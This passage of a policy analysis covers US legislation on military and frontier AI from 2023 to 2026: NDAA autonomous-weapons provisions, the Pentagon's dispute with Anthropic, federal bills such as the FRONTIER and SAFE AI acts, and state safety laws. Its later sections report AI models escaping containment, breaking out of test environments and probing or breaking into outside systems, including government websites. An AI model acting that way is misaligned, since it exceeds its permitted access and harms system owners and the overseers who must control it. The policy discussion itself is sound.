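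In the next three acts Congress paid particular attention to autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon governs through its own policy, Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in 2023). The directive's strictest rules apply to weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", such as a drone that finds a military installation and fires on it without anyone confirming the target.

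The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that this does not require a person to control the weapon manually. An officer who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then operates on its own.

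Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon twice. The Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether formal development can begin. Later, the head of policy, the head of acquisition and the vice chairman decide whether the military can deploy the weapon. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

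The directive therefore sets a procedure and contains no ban. Because it is an internal policy, a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Legislators responded with reporting requirements. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain why it made the change. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves or deploys, including those that received a waiver. It also states as policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

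### Four provisions in the fiscal 2026 act

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days each time it waives the directive. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, but can include a classified annex.

The section's weakness is that Congress put no limit on the waivers themselves. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon also does not have to notify Congress again if it extends a waiver past the expected date, so an exception that Congress heard about once could last for years. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) nonetheless calls the section a small but critical step. Amos Toh is a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that often criticises national security agencies.

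Section 1535 is the provision that comes closest to addressing fears about advanced AI. It creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to prepare the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. The committee must forecast how the technology might reach AGI, assess how it would affect military operations and what rival states could do with it, and write a strategy for adopting and overseeing it. The strategy must include guardrails that preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse.

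The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it had done so. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. It need only meet once a quarter, so its members might meet three or four times before they report. It has no staff or budget of its own, and it closes at the end of 2027. The senior officials on it may also hand the work to subordinates with less power.

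Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, claims in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped shape both the House and Senate versions of section 1535. The group promises that the country will prepare responsibly for AGI and will not fall behind in adopting it. After the act passed, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on the committee, and his letter suggested a focus on competition with China. If legislators who follow up on the section ask mostly about competition, it could lose its purpose of preparing responsibly for AGI.

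Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses. A team led by the department's chief digital and AI officer must write a standard assessment framework by June 2027, covering performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. The department must then assess its major systems by January 2028. Developers release new frontier models many times a year, so some models in use when the team began may be long out of date by then.

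Congress also set no minimum score for models and did not define terms such as "governance structures". The duty to assess covers systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding those used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems, used for the most consequential purposes, may have only a handful of users. A safety engineer would most want to test those systems. Section 1533 therefore provides only limited pre-release testing even for the Pentagon, and it gives no agency a say over what a company sells to anyone else.

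Section 1513 has the most direct effect on companies. It requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI systems, with protections against insiders, tampering by adversaries, and "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The Pentagon must then change its procurement rules, or take similar action, to apply these practices to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. This is the closest the act comes to a duty to protect model weights, and companies would have to meet it to sell to the Pentagon.

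The only deadline Congress set was for a progress report, due on 16 June 2026. It also told the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's department will give security enough weight. Hegseth wrote in his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Toh objects instead that the section does not address the personal data that agencies or hackers could extract from a model.

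No source gives an official count of how many of the act's AI provisions speed adoption and how many restrain it. Basumallik and colleagues say only that many do the former. Between them, their commentary, Toh's article and GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describe eleven, and these sort roughly as follows:

- Two mainly speed things up: the task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try AI safely, and joint technology research with Israel and other partners.
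- Six mainly add checks or security: the waiver notices, the contractor security framework, a cybersecurity policy for the department's own AI, testing standards for public models used by intelligence agencies, a ban on DeepSeek and other foreign AI products, and a rule on missile defence.
- Three do both: the AGI committee, the model assessments, and a section that has intelligence agencies share AI systems and track how fair, lawful and safe they are.

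This sample is biased towards safeguards because two of the three sources set out to discuss governance. Even so, only two of the eleven provisions forbid anything outright, and neither concerns how the government may use American AI on people. One is the ban on foreign products. The other stops the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription service and reserves decisions to fire for federal employees and the armed forces. Toh links that section to companies that hoped to own and license parts of the proposed Golden Dome missile shield. Although the section keeps humans in charge of a weapon, it grew out of a fear of depending on contractors.

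### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The same fear was central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026. In 2025 the department had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In a January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop both limits or lose the department's business.

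Pentagon officials said that they had no plans for either use and that existing law and policy already controlled both. They objected that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces conduct lawful operations. This is a reasonable concern, since a company that can forbid a use might interrupt it during a war. Legislators had expressed a similar concern in the missile defence section a few weeks earlier.

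Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied partly with security arguments of his own. He said current models were not reliable enough to choose targets alone and would put American soldiers and civilians at risk. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from data that agencies can buy legally. The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and the department can change it, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than the government had set for itself.

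After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive contracts, a power Congress created in the fiscal 2011 defence bill. The statute defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and officials had previously used such measures against companies with ties to foreign rivals. In the terms of securitization theory, officials treated an American company as a security threat because of its safety conditions.

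Anthropic sued in March, claiming the government was punishing it for its views. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures and found that the company was likely to prove retaliation. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case.

The White House also moved to take such choices away from suppliers. On 5 June a presidential memorandum on national security gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing so that it could quickly acquire the most advanced models from several companies. Basumallik and colleagues note that the memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command".

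Several Democrats in Congress introduced bills on military AI within a few weeks. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists proposals from Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, who worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. On 8 June Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate armed services committee, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defence spending, introduced another bill. Two days later the committee finished a defence bill that largely followed the Coons-Reed text, which the committee's Republican majority had accepted into the draft. In July Representative Don Beyer introduced the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives.

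Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) credits the Anthropic dispute for the Senate provisions, and both concern lethal force without human judgment and the tracking of people in the United States. But there are other possible causes. Small Wars Journal (2026) ties Kelly's measure to the rapid spread of AI in the war with Iran and in Ukraine, and the president ordered a rewrite of the directive only days before the committee voted. In 2023, long before Anthropic had any military contract, members of both parties had also sought to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. The dispute probably explains the surveillance clause and some of the urgency, but much less of the rest.

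### House and Senate texts for fiscal 2027

The House and Senate armed services committees took different approaches to the same subjects. In the comparison below, the House text is the version that the subcommittee on cyber and innovation published in May 2026 (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The Senate column is based on descriptions of the June bill by the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Arms Control Association and Bloomberg Law.

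| Subject | House subcommittee text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon updates Directive 3000.09 within a year, following a list of required elements | Congress puts the review process and detailed standards into statute |
| Nuclear weapons | No rule in this subcommittee's text | AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |
| Surveillance | No rule in this subcommittee's text | The military may not use the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States |
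| Incident reporting | A department-wide programme with duties to report and repair | A central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Buying and deploying AI | New models on Pentagon platforms within 30 days of their public release | AI agents across the department "at scale and speed", plus security standards for them |

The House version would set the topics that the Pentagon's new weapons policy must cover but leave most of the details to the department. The policy would have to classify systems by their autonomy and the severity of possible consequences, set testing requirements to match, and require records that investigators can audit. Any requirements for human override would have to be "realistic and combat-effective", and the department could continue existing operations while it writes the rules. Toh notes that the directive reserves its strictest review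 for fully autonomous weapons. The House version is broader than that review in one respect, because it also covers AI that only recommends targets to a person, which is how armies already use a great deal of AI.

The Senate version itself sets requirements for systems that select targets. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, with a fail-safe that returns it to manual control. The military must keep records of how a system selected its targets, and operational testers must check that it works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

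The Coons-Reed bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) requires that human operators can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended or illegal behavior". This wording closely follows the shutdown requirement in the Pentagon's own AI principles, which began as advice from the Defense Innovation Board. The senators added the word "illegal" and explicitly gave the job to human operators. The Pentagon adopted the principles in 2020 without going through Congress, and the 2026 bill would make the shutdown requirement a congressional check on the department.

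Other drafts would have gone further than the committee's. Kelly's Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would have required the Pentagon's chief operational tester to publish standards for testing the AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together. Gillibrand wanted to forbid AI from choosing nuclear targets as well as from launching nuclear weapons. The committee left out the targeting ban, and the Arms Control Association found its text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The committee's bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Basumallik and colleagues noted that the bill does not mention the waiver process in Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still excuse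 a weapon from the review.

The House version has the more detailed provisions on AI incidents. Military staff and contractors would have to report an AI system that causes unintended harm, exceeds its approved limits, badly degrades a mission, or behaves in a way that could foreseeably have done serious harm. Officials would then sort each report by whether it needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response. In the most serious category, the department would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that the fixes are in place before it continues using the system. People who report in good faith would be protected from retaliation, an idea from safety reporting in other industries. The programme is similar to the 2025 proposal for an incident regime covering AI developers, but it would apply only to the Pentagon's own systems, and Congress would receive only an annual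 report.

The procurement provisions, by contrast, favour speed. The House subcommittee wants a framework for approving and deploying a commercial model on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of the model's release. The framework would include adversarial testing and a supply-chain review, but nobody has shown that testers can find a frontier model's serious faults that quickly. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as more favourable to industry throughout its procurement sections and the Senate as sometimes more rigid, with new reporting duties and travel limits on officials who miss their targets. The Senate bill also orders a study of whether reliance on AI is eroding essential military skills, a safety question that few civilian bills have raised.

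Everything in the table is committee text, and negotiators can soften or drop any of it, as they did with the chip amendment in 2025. The research title of the compromise bill of 8 December 2026 includes a pilot programme that uses automated tools to monitor data security in AI systems, and the House subcommittee's proposed register of military test sites. That title is little evidence of what happened to the weapons and incident rules, because the House had placed them in a separate title on cyberspace.

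### Whether military adoption weakens safety

Critics argue that the defence bill is lowering the standards the government accepts. Toh finds the fiscal 2026 act contradictory because Congress addresses a few of the dangers of AI while pushing agencies to depend on industry faster. His strongest evidence is a warning from the Army's chief technology officer that a battlefield communications system from Anduril, Palantir and other companies was a "black box", and that the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army says it has since dealt with the faults. Toh also objects that Congress raised the contract value above which companies must certify their costs from $2 million to $10 million, and exempted many technology companies altogether. This objection is mostly about price, but it matters to safety if officials lose a reason to examine a product early.

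Toh makes a similar complaint about the rules for intelligence agencies. The agencies must track the fairness, safety and lawfulness of their AI, but President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI had gone much further, naming unlawful discrimination as a danger and calling for independent reviews and whistleblower protection. Congress wrote the general aim into law but left out most of the method. However, agencies could waive the memorandum's safeguards, and a later president can cancel a memorandum more easily than a statute.

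The Pentagon's budget request for the year also supports the critics' case. The Senate committee gave the job of testing autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the Arms Control Association reports that the request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Giving a testing duty to an office that may lack the staff to carry it out is a good example of what Toh calls box-checking.

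The usual argument for using the defence bill is that it is the one bill that passes, so anyone who wants binding limits on military AI has to accept the rest of it, including provisions that speed adoption. Congress first asked to be told about changes to Directive 3000.09, then asked for yearly reports, then for notice of each waiver, and a committee later proposed writing standards into law. Basumallik and colleagues see this as progress, but they don't think stricter rules are always better. They suggest that if Congress does legislate in detail, the rules should expire after a year or two so that members have to revisit them.

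The reply is convincing about the Pentagon, where the alternative to a weak statute has usually been an internal policy that the next secretary can rewrite. It is much less convincing about the general public. Four years of defence acts have produced inventories, reports, frameworks and a committee, and the measures that bind private companies mostly do so through contracts the companies can decline. Critics of military AI still bring their proposals to the same bill. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asked Congress to write "robust guardrails" into the act for fiscal 2027.

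## Bills in Congress and the states, with and without a security argument

Most of the defence bill does not apply to developers without government contracts. Binding rules for such developers have to come from ordinary legislation, and by early December 2026 neither chamber of Congress had passed a stand-alone bill regulating frontier models. The evidence therefore comes from what sponsors asked for, whom they wanted in charge, and how their bills changed.

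A security argument rarely changes which committee gets a bill on AI companies. These bills usually go to the House Energy and Commerce Committee or to the Senate commerce committee, which Ted Cruz has chaired since January 2025. Sponsors who talk about weapons still have to persuade legislators who usually deal with business issues.

### Licensing, extreme risks and discrimination, 2023 to 2025

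According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for them in May before a Senate judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. In September the two senators published a short legislative framework. An independent body would license sophisticated general-purpose models, as well as AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have to test their models before deployment and report adverse incidents. People harmed by AI could sue, and Section 230 would not protect AI companies. The framework listed limits on exports of chips and models to China and Russia under a separate national security heading.

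The framework covered most of the nine measures, but national security was the stated reason for only some of them. It never became a single bill. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the Section 230 part by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Cruz blocked it.

Four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a much narrower framework in April 2024. It covered only AI that helps someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or mount cyberattacks. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have to follow know-your-customer rules, and developers would have to notify the government before training a frontier model and get a licence before deploying it. With Maggie Hassan, the four turned the framework into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which proposed a review office in the Commerce Department.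 They introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it expired with that Congress two weeks later.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is older. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced versions in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025. Under the bill, companies that use automated systems for important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, would have to assess the systems' effects, including bias, and report to the Federal Trade Commission. No committee has held a markup on any version.

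Sponsors put these bills to the same legislature at about the same time, so comparing them comes close to testing the security argument. None of them passed. The security bill had the support of two Republicans from the start, while the discrimination bill remained a Democratic effort through four attempts. But the bill from Romney's group targeted a handful of AI developers, and Wyden's would have reached lenders, insurers and employers across the economy, so it had more potential opponents whatever argument its sponsors used.

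In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. It replaced their earlier proposal for an independent licensing body with a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. This moved their approach closer to the security agencies, but testers would still consider threats to civil liberties and the labour market as well as loss of control and weaponisation by foreign adversaries. Liability went into a separate bill that Hawley introduced with Richard Durbin. S. 2938 was still in committee a year later.

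### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in early June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Most of its 45 sections concern subjects such as schools, labour data and research computing, but Title I covers frontier models (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Developers would publish their safety frameworks and evaluation results, and report critical incidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would become a separate agency with $100 million a year. It would license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations, to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

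Bullock considers this the best federal framework up to that point because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the published documents, which California cannot easily do. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with the state's law by publishing a cursory description of its precautions. But Bullock found the draft unclear about what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's precautions inadequate, so a developer could hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the advice.

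On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It has three tiers, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations publishes a report on each new frontier model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A developer that also has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework, covering the security of its model weights among other things, and undergo a yearly audit.
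- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending must also keep a licensed verification organisation on permanent watch.

If the verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal needs a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day.

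The emergency power was the main addition since June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the two texts, says the FRONTIER Act is still a bill about visibility, but now with "a big stick attached". Between the two versions, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. Obernolte and Trahan's bill makes its emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The sequence suggests they wanted to replace improvised security powers with a procedure, as Bullock had urged. If so, the government's own use of security powers became a reason to legislate.

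The FRONTIER Act's wording seems to come mostly from California. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised AI committing a cyberattack or a serious crime, or a model evading control. California's SB 53 has almost the same definition and the same thresholds. One small difference is the most specific trace of Mythos in the bill. SB 53 refers to help with CBRN weapons, and Obernolte and Trahan added cyber weapons, so their definition also covers a person using a model to write an attack tool, the danger that Mythos had made vivid.

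*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) takes its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a civilian measure that Congress passed as part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA. This shows that a provision in a defence act can remain useful for years, though drafters would borrow a statutory definition from almost anywhere.

The sponsors did not lead with national security. Obernolte promised protection from catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and continued American leadership (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Democrat Scott Peters emphasised uniform standards in place of fifty sets of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Trahan told a rally in September that her bill would make the Commerce Department responsible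 for AI safety, in public view, instead of leaving it "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The official in charge, however, would be the under secretary for AI security.

Another bill from the same day relied entirely on the security argument. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with a House member from each party, proposed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let AI companies share information about "distillation attacks", in which a foreign rival trains its own model on the outputs of an American one (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it had sponsors from both parties in both chambers at once. But it mainly permits companies to cooperate and requires little of them.

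### Proposals from the autumn of 2026

In September, Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a tougher bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

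Cruz's part in these talks is the best evidence that a security argument can win over a sceptic. He was known for opposing AI regulation, yet he was discussing a power to block releases. He said the work concerned catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, a narrower scope than Romney's in 2024. But the talks had stopped by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that no committee vote could happen before the election.

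Two attempts to bypass the committee also failed. The Senate blocked John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, when he tried to speed up a bill requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced models (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*). On 29 September Mark Warner, the vice chair of the intelligence committee, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Risk Management and Security Act, but his office said Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner's attempt failed even though he had security credentials and his bill had "security" in its title.

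In the House, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, promoted the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a shutdown mechanism in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. Members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of other AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Sponsors chose different kinds of names, from the procedural AI Incident Reporting Act to the American AI Security Act, whose title appeals to the nation. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

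The strongest proposals came after the November election. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring approval before any advanced model could be released. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally.

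Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. These powers would, in effect, let the agency forbid fully automated AI development. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The draft's weakness is that most provisions would take 18 months to begin, though emergency orders would be available almost at once.

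The table lists the main proposals and the measures that each contains.

| Proposal | Main harms | Who would run it | Measures from the nine | Furthest point by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Broad, including harm to consumers and children | New independent body | Testing, incident reporting, licensing, liability, chip controls | Never became one bill |
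| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks | Commerce | Testing; the framework behind it also proposed licences | Expired in January 2025 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2019 to 2025 | Unfair automated decisions | Federal Trade Commission | Protection against discrimination | No markup |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Loss of control, weapons, damage to civil liberties | Energy | Testing | Sponsors asked for a vote |
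| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Commerce | Published plans, incident reporting | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Commerce | Published plans, incident reporting, weight security, temporary blocking | Introduced, then revised |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Loss of control | Homeland Security | Power to order shutdown | No floor vote |
| SAFE AI Act, late 2026 | Loss of control, wider public safety | Commerce | Testing, incident reporting, published plans, blocking, liability | Discussion draft |
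| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Dangers from the most advanced models | Commerce | Outside testing, licensing | Introduced |

The main 2026 proposals leave out human control over weapons because that issue stayed in the defence bill and in bills about the Pentagon. They leave out discrimination for a different reason. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would probably not qualify. But California had already set that threshold in a law that was not written for national security.

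### Mythos, Hugging Face and the September warnings

The bills mostly changed after each event, whether or not it involved a foreign enemy, as we would expect if events moved Congress more than arguments did. Mythos came in April and the first Obernolte–Trahan draft in June. Trahan credited Mythos for her support, but by June there were several other reasons to publish a federal draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois had just passed its own safety bill and the White House had just issued an order on AI security.

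The next event is a cleaner test because nobody could blame China for it. In July a containment failure at OpenAI affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. The danger was that developers could not control their own systems. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that by late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup of the bill and for new language on containing models. He wanted developers to have to prevent a loss of control, which the July text would have required them only to report.

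In September, Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic had pushed the Senate talks forward, accused both Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote on S. 2938. They said that recent break-ins by AI agents had removed doubts about whether such agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported that month that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, and OpenAI's cases included American and Australian government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

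The SAFE AI Act has the clearest link to an incident. When its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" and listed public safety, critical infrastructure and national security among the things at risk (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). National security is one of several reasons she gave, and the provisions on pacing and human oversight respond to the fear of losing control. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act followed a warning rather than an incident, and Rep. George Whitesides's office ties it to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies.

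So events explain the content of the 2026 bills better than talk of adversaries does, but they explain much less about votes. Solender notes that Congress tends to cooperate after crises, as it did on infrastructure spending and chips after the pandemic, but this time the House left for a six-week recess. President Trump called the warnings a hoax. In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". He cited the race with China as a reason not to act, which fits Gilad Abiri's account of how the security argument works.

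Johnson might have refused to hold a vote even without the China argument. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found both parties divided internally, and the president opposed new limits on American AI companies. As a speaker from the president's party, Johnson had good reason to avoid a vote that would embarrass the White House.

### What the companies asked for

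OpenAI's position on federal regulation has changed several times. It supported licences in 2023, opposed California's main safety bill in 2024, asked for preemption in 2025, and called for mandatory federal rules in September 2026. That month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow its progress, and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the promise the same day. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation", and wanted the law to require independent monitors.

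Congress rejected preemption in 2025, when the industry and the White House both wanted it, and passed no mandatory rules in 2026 after developers had publicly asked for them. Legislators were therefore not simply following the companies.

Lobbying may still have shaped the details. One of the people who described the Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft to Reuters was a lobbyist involved in the talks. Companies also benefited from the timing of their voluntary promises, which made a law seem less urgent. Johnson's argument that firms should slow down on their own if they wished relied on their offer to do so. Industry leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill.

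A coalition of campaign groups had warned against that outcome two weeks earlier. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signers, who included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes. They appealed to national security once and wrote more about public trust and "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The organisations had different reasons for signing, and a consumer group has little reason to make an argument about China.

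Companies and investors also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the industry, planned to spend millions of dollars opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Such spending can discourage legislators who never meet a lobbyist, and its influence does not show in the wording of a bill.

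### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures can't run intelligence agencies or control exports, so their bills show which safety rules pass when national security is a secondary argument. California's first major attempt at such rules, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and undergo outside audits. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the industry (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025)).

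Both sides used security arguments. OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that frontier AI should be regulated federally instead because of its implications for national security. Wiener answered with endorsements from a retired Air Force general, Jack Shanahan, and a former assistant defence secretary, Andrew Weber. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September mainly for another reason. He said it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. He accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

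A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which still addressed catastrophic risk but dropped the power to prevent a release. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise serious dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill but said it would have preferred a federal law.

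New York followed a similar path faster. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines and moved the law closer to SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will enforce the rules. Illinois added mandatory outside audits in 2026. Bullock worries that auditors paid by the developers will compete to be the least demanding. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three laws.

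Requirements to publish plans and report incidents became law without depending on a security argument, but the power to block a model did not become law. This weakens the claim that national security framing made intrusive measures unpopular, since governors removed those measures for their own reasons. It also weakens the claim that only a security argument could get safety rules passed. In Congress, the most that can be credited to the security argument so far is that it led a Republican committee chairman to discuss a blocking power that both governors had refused.

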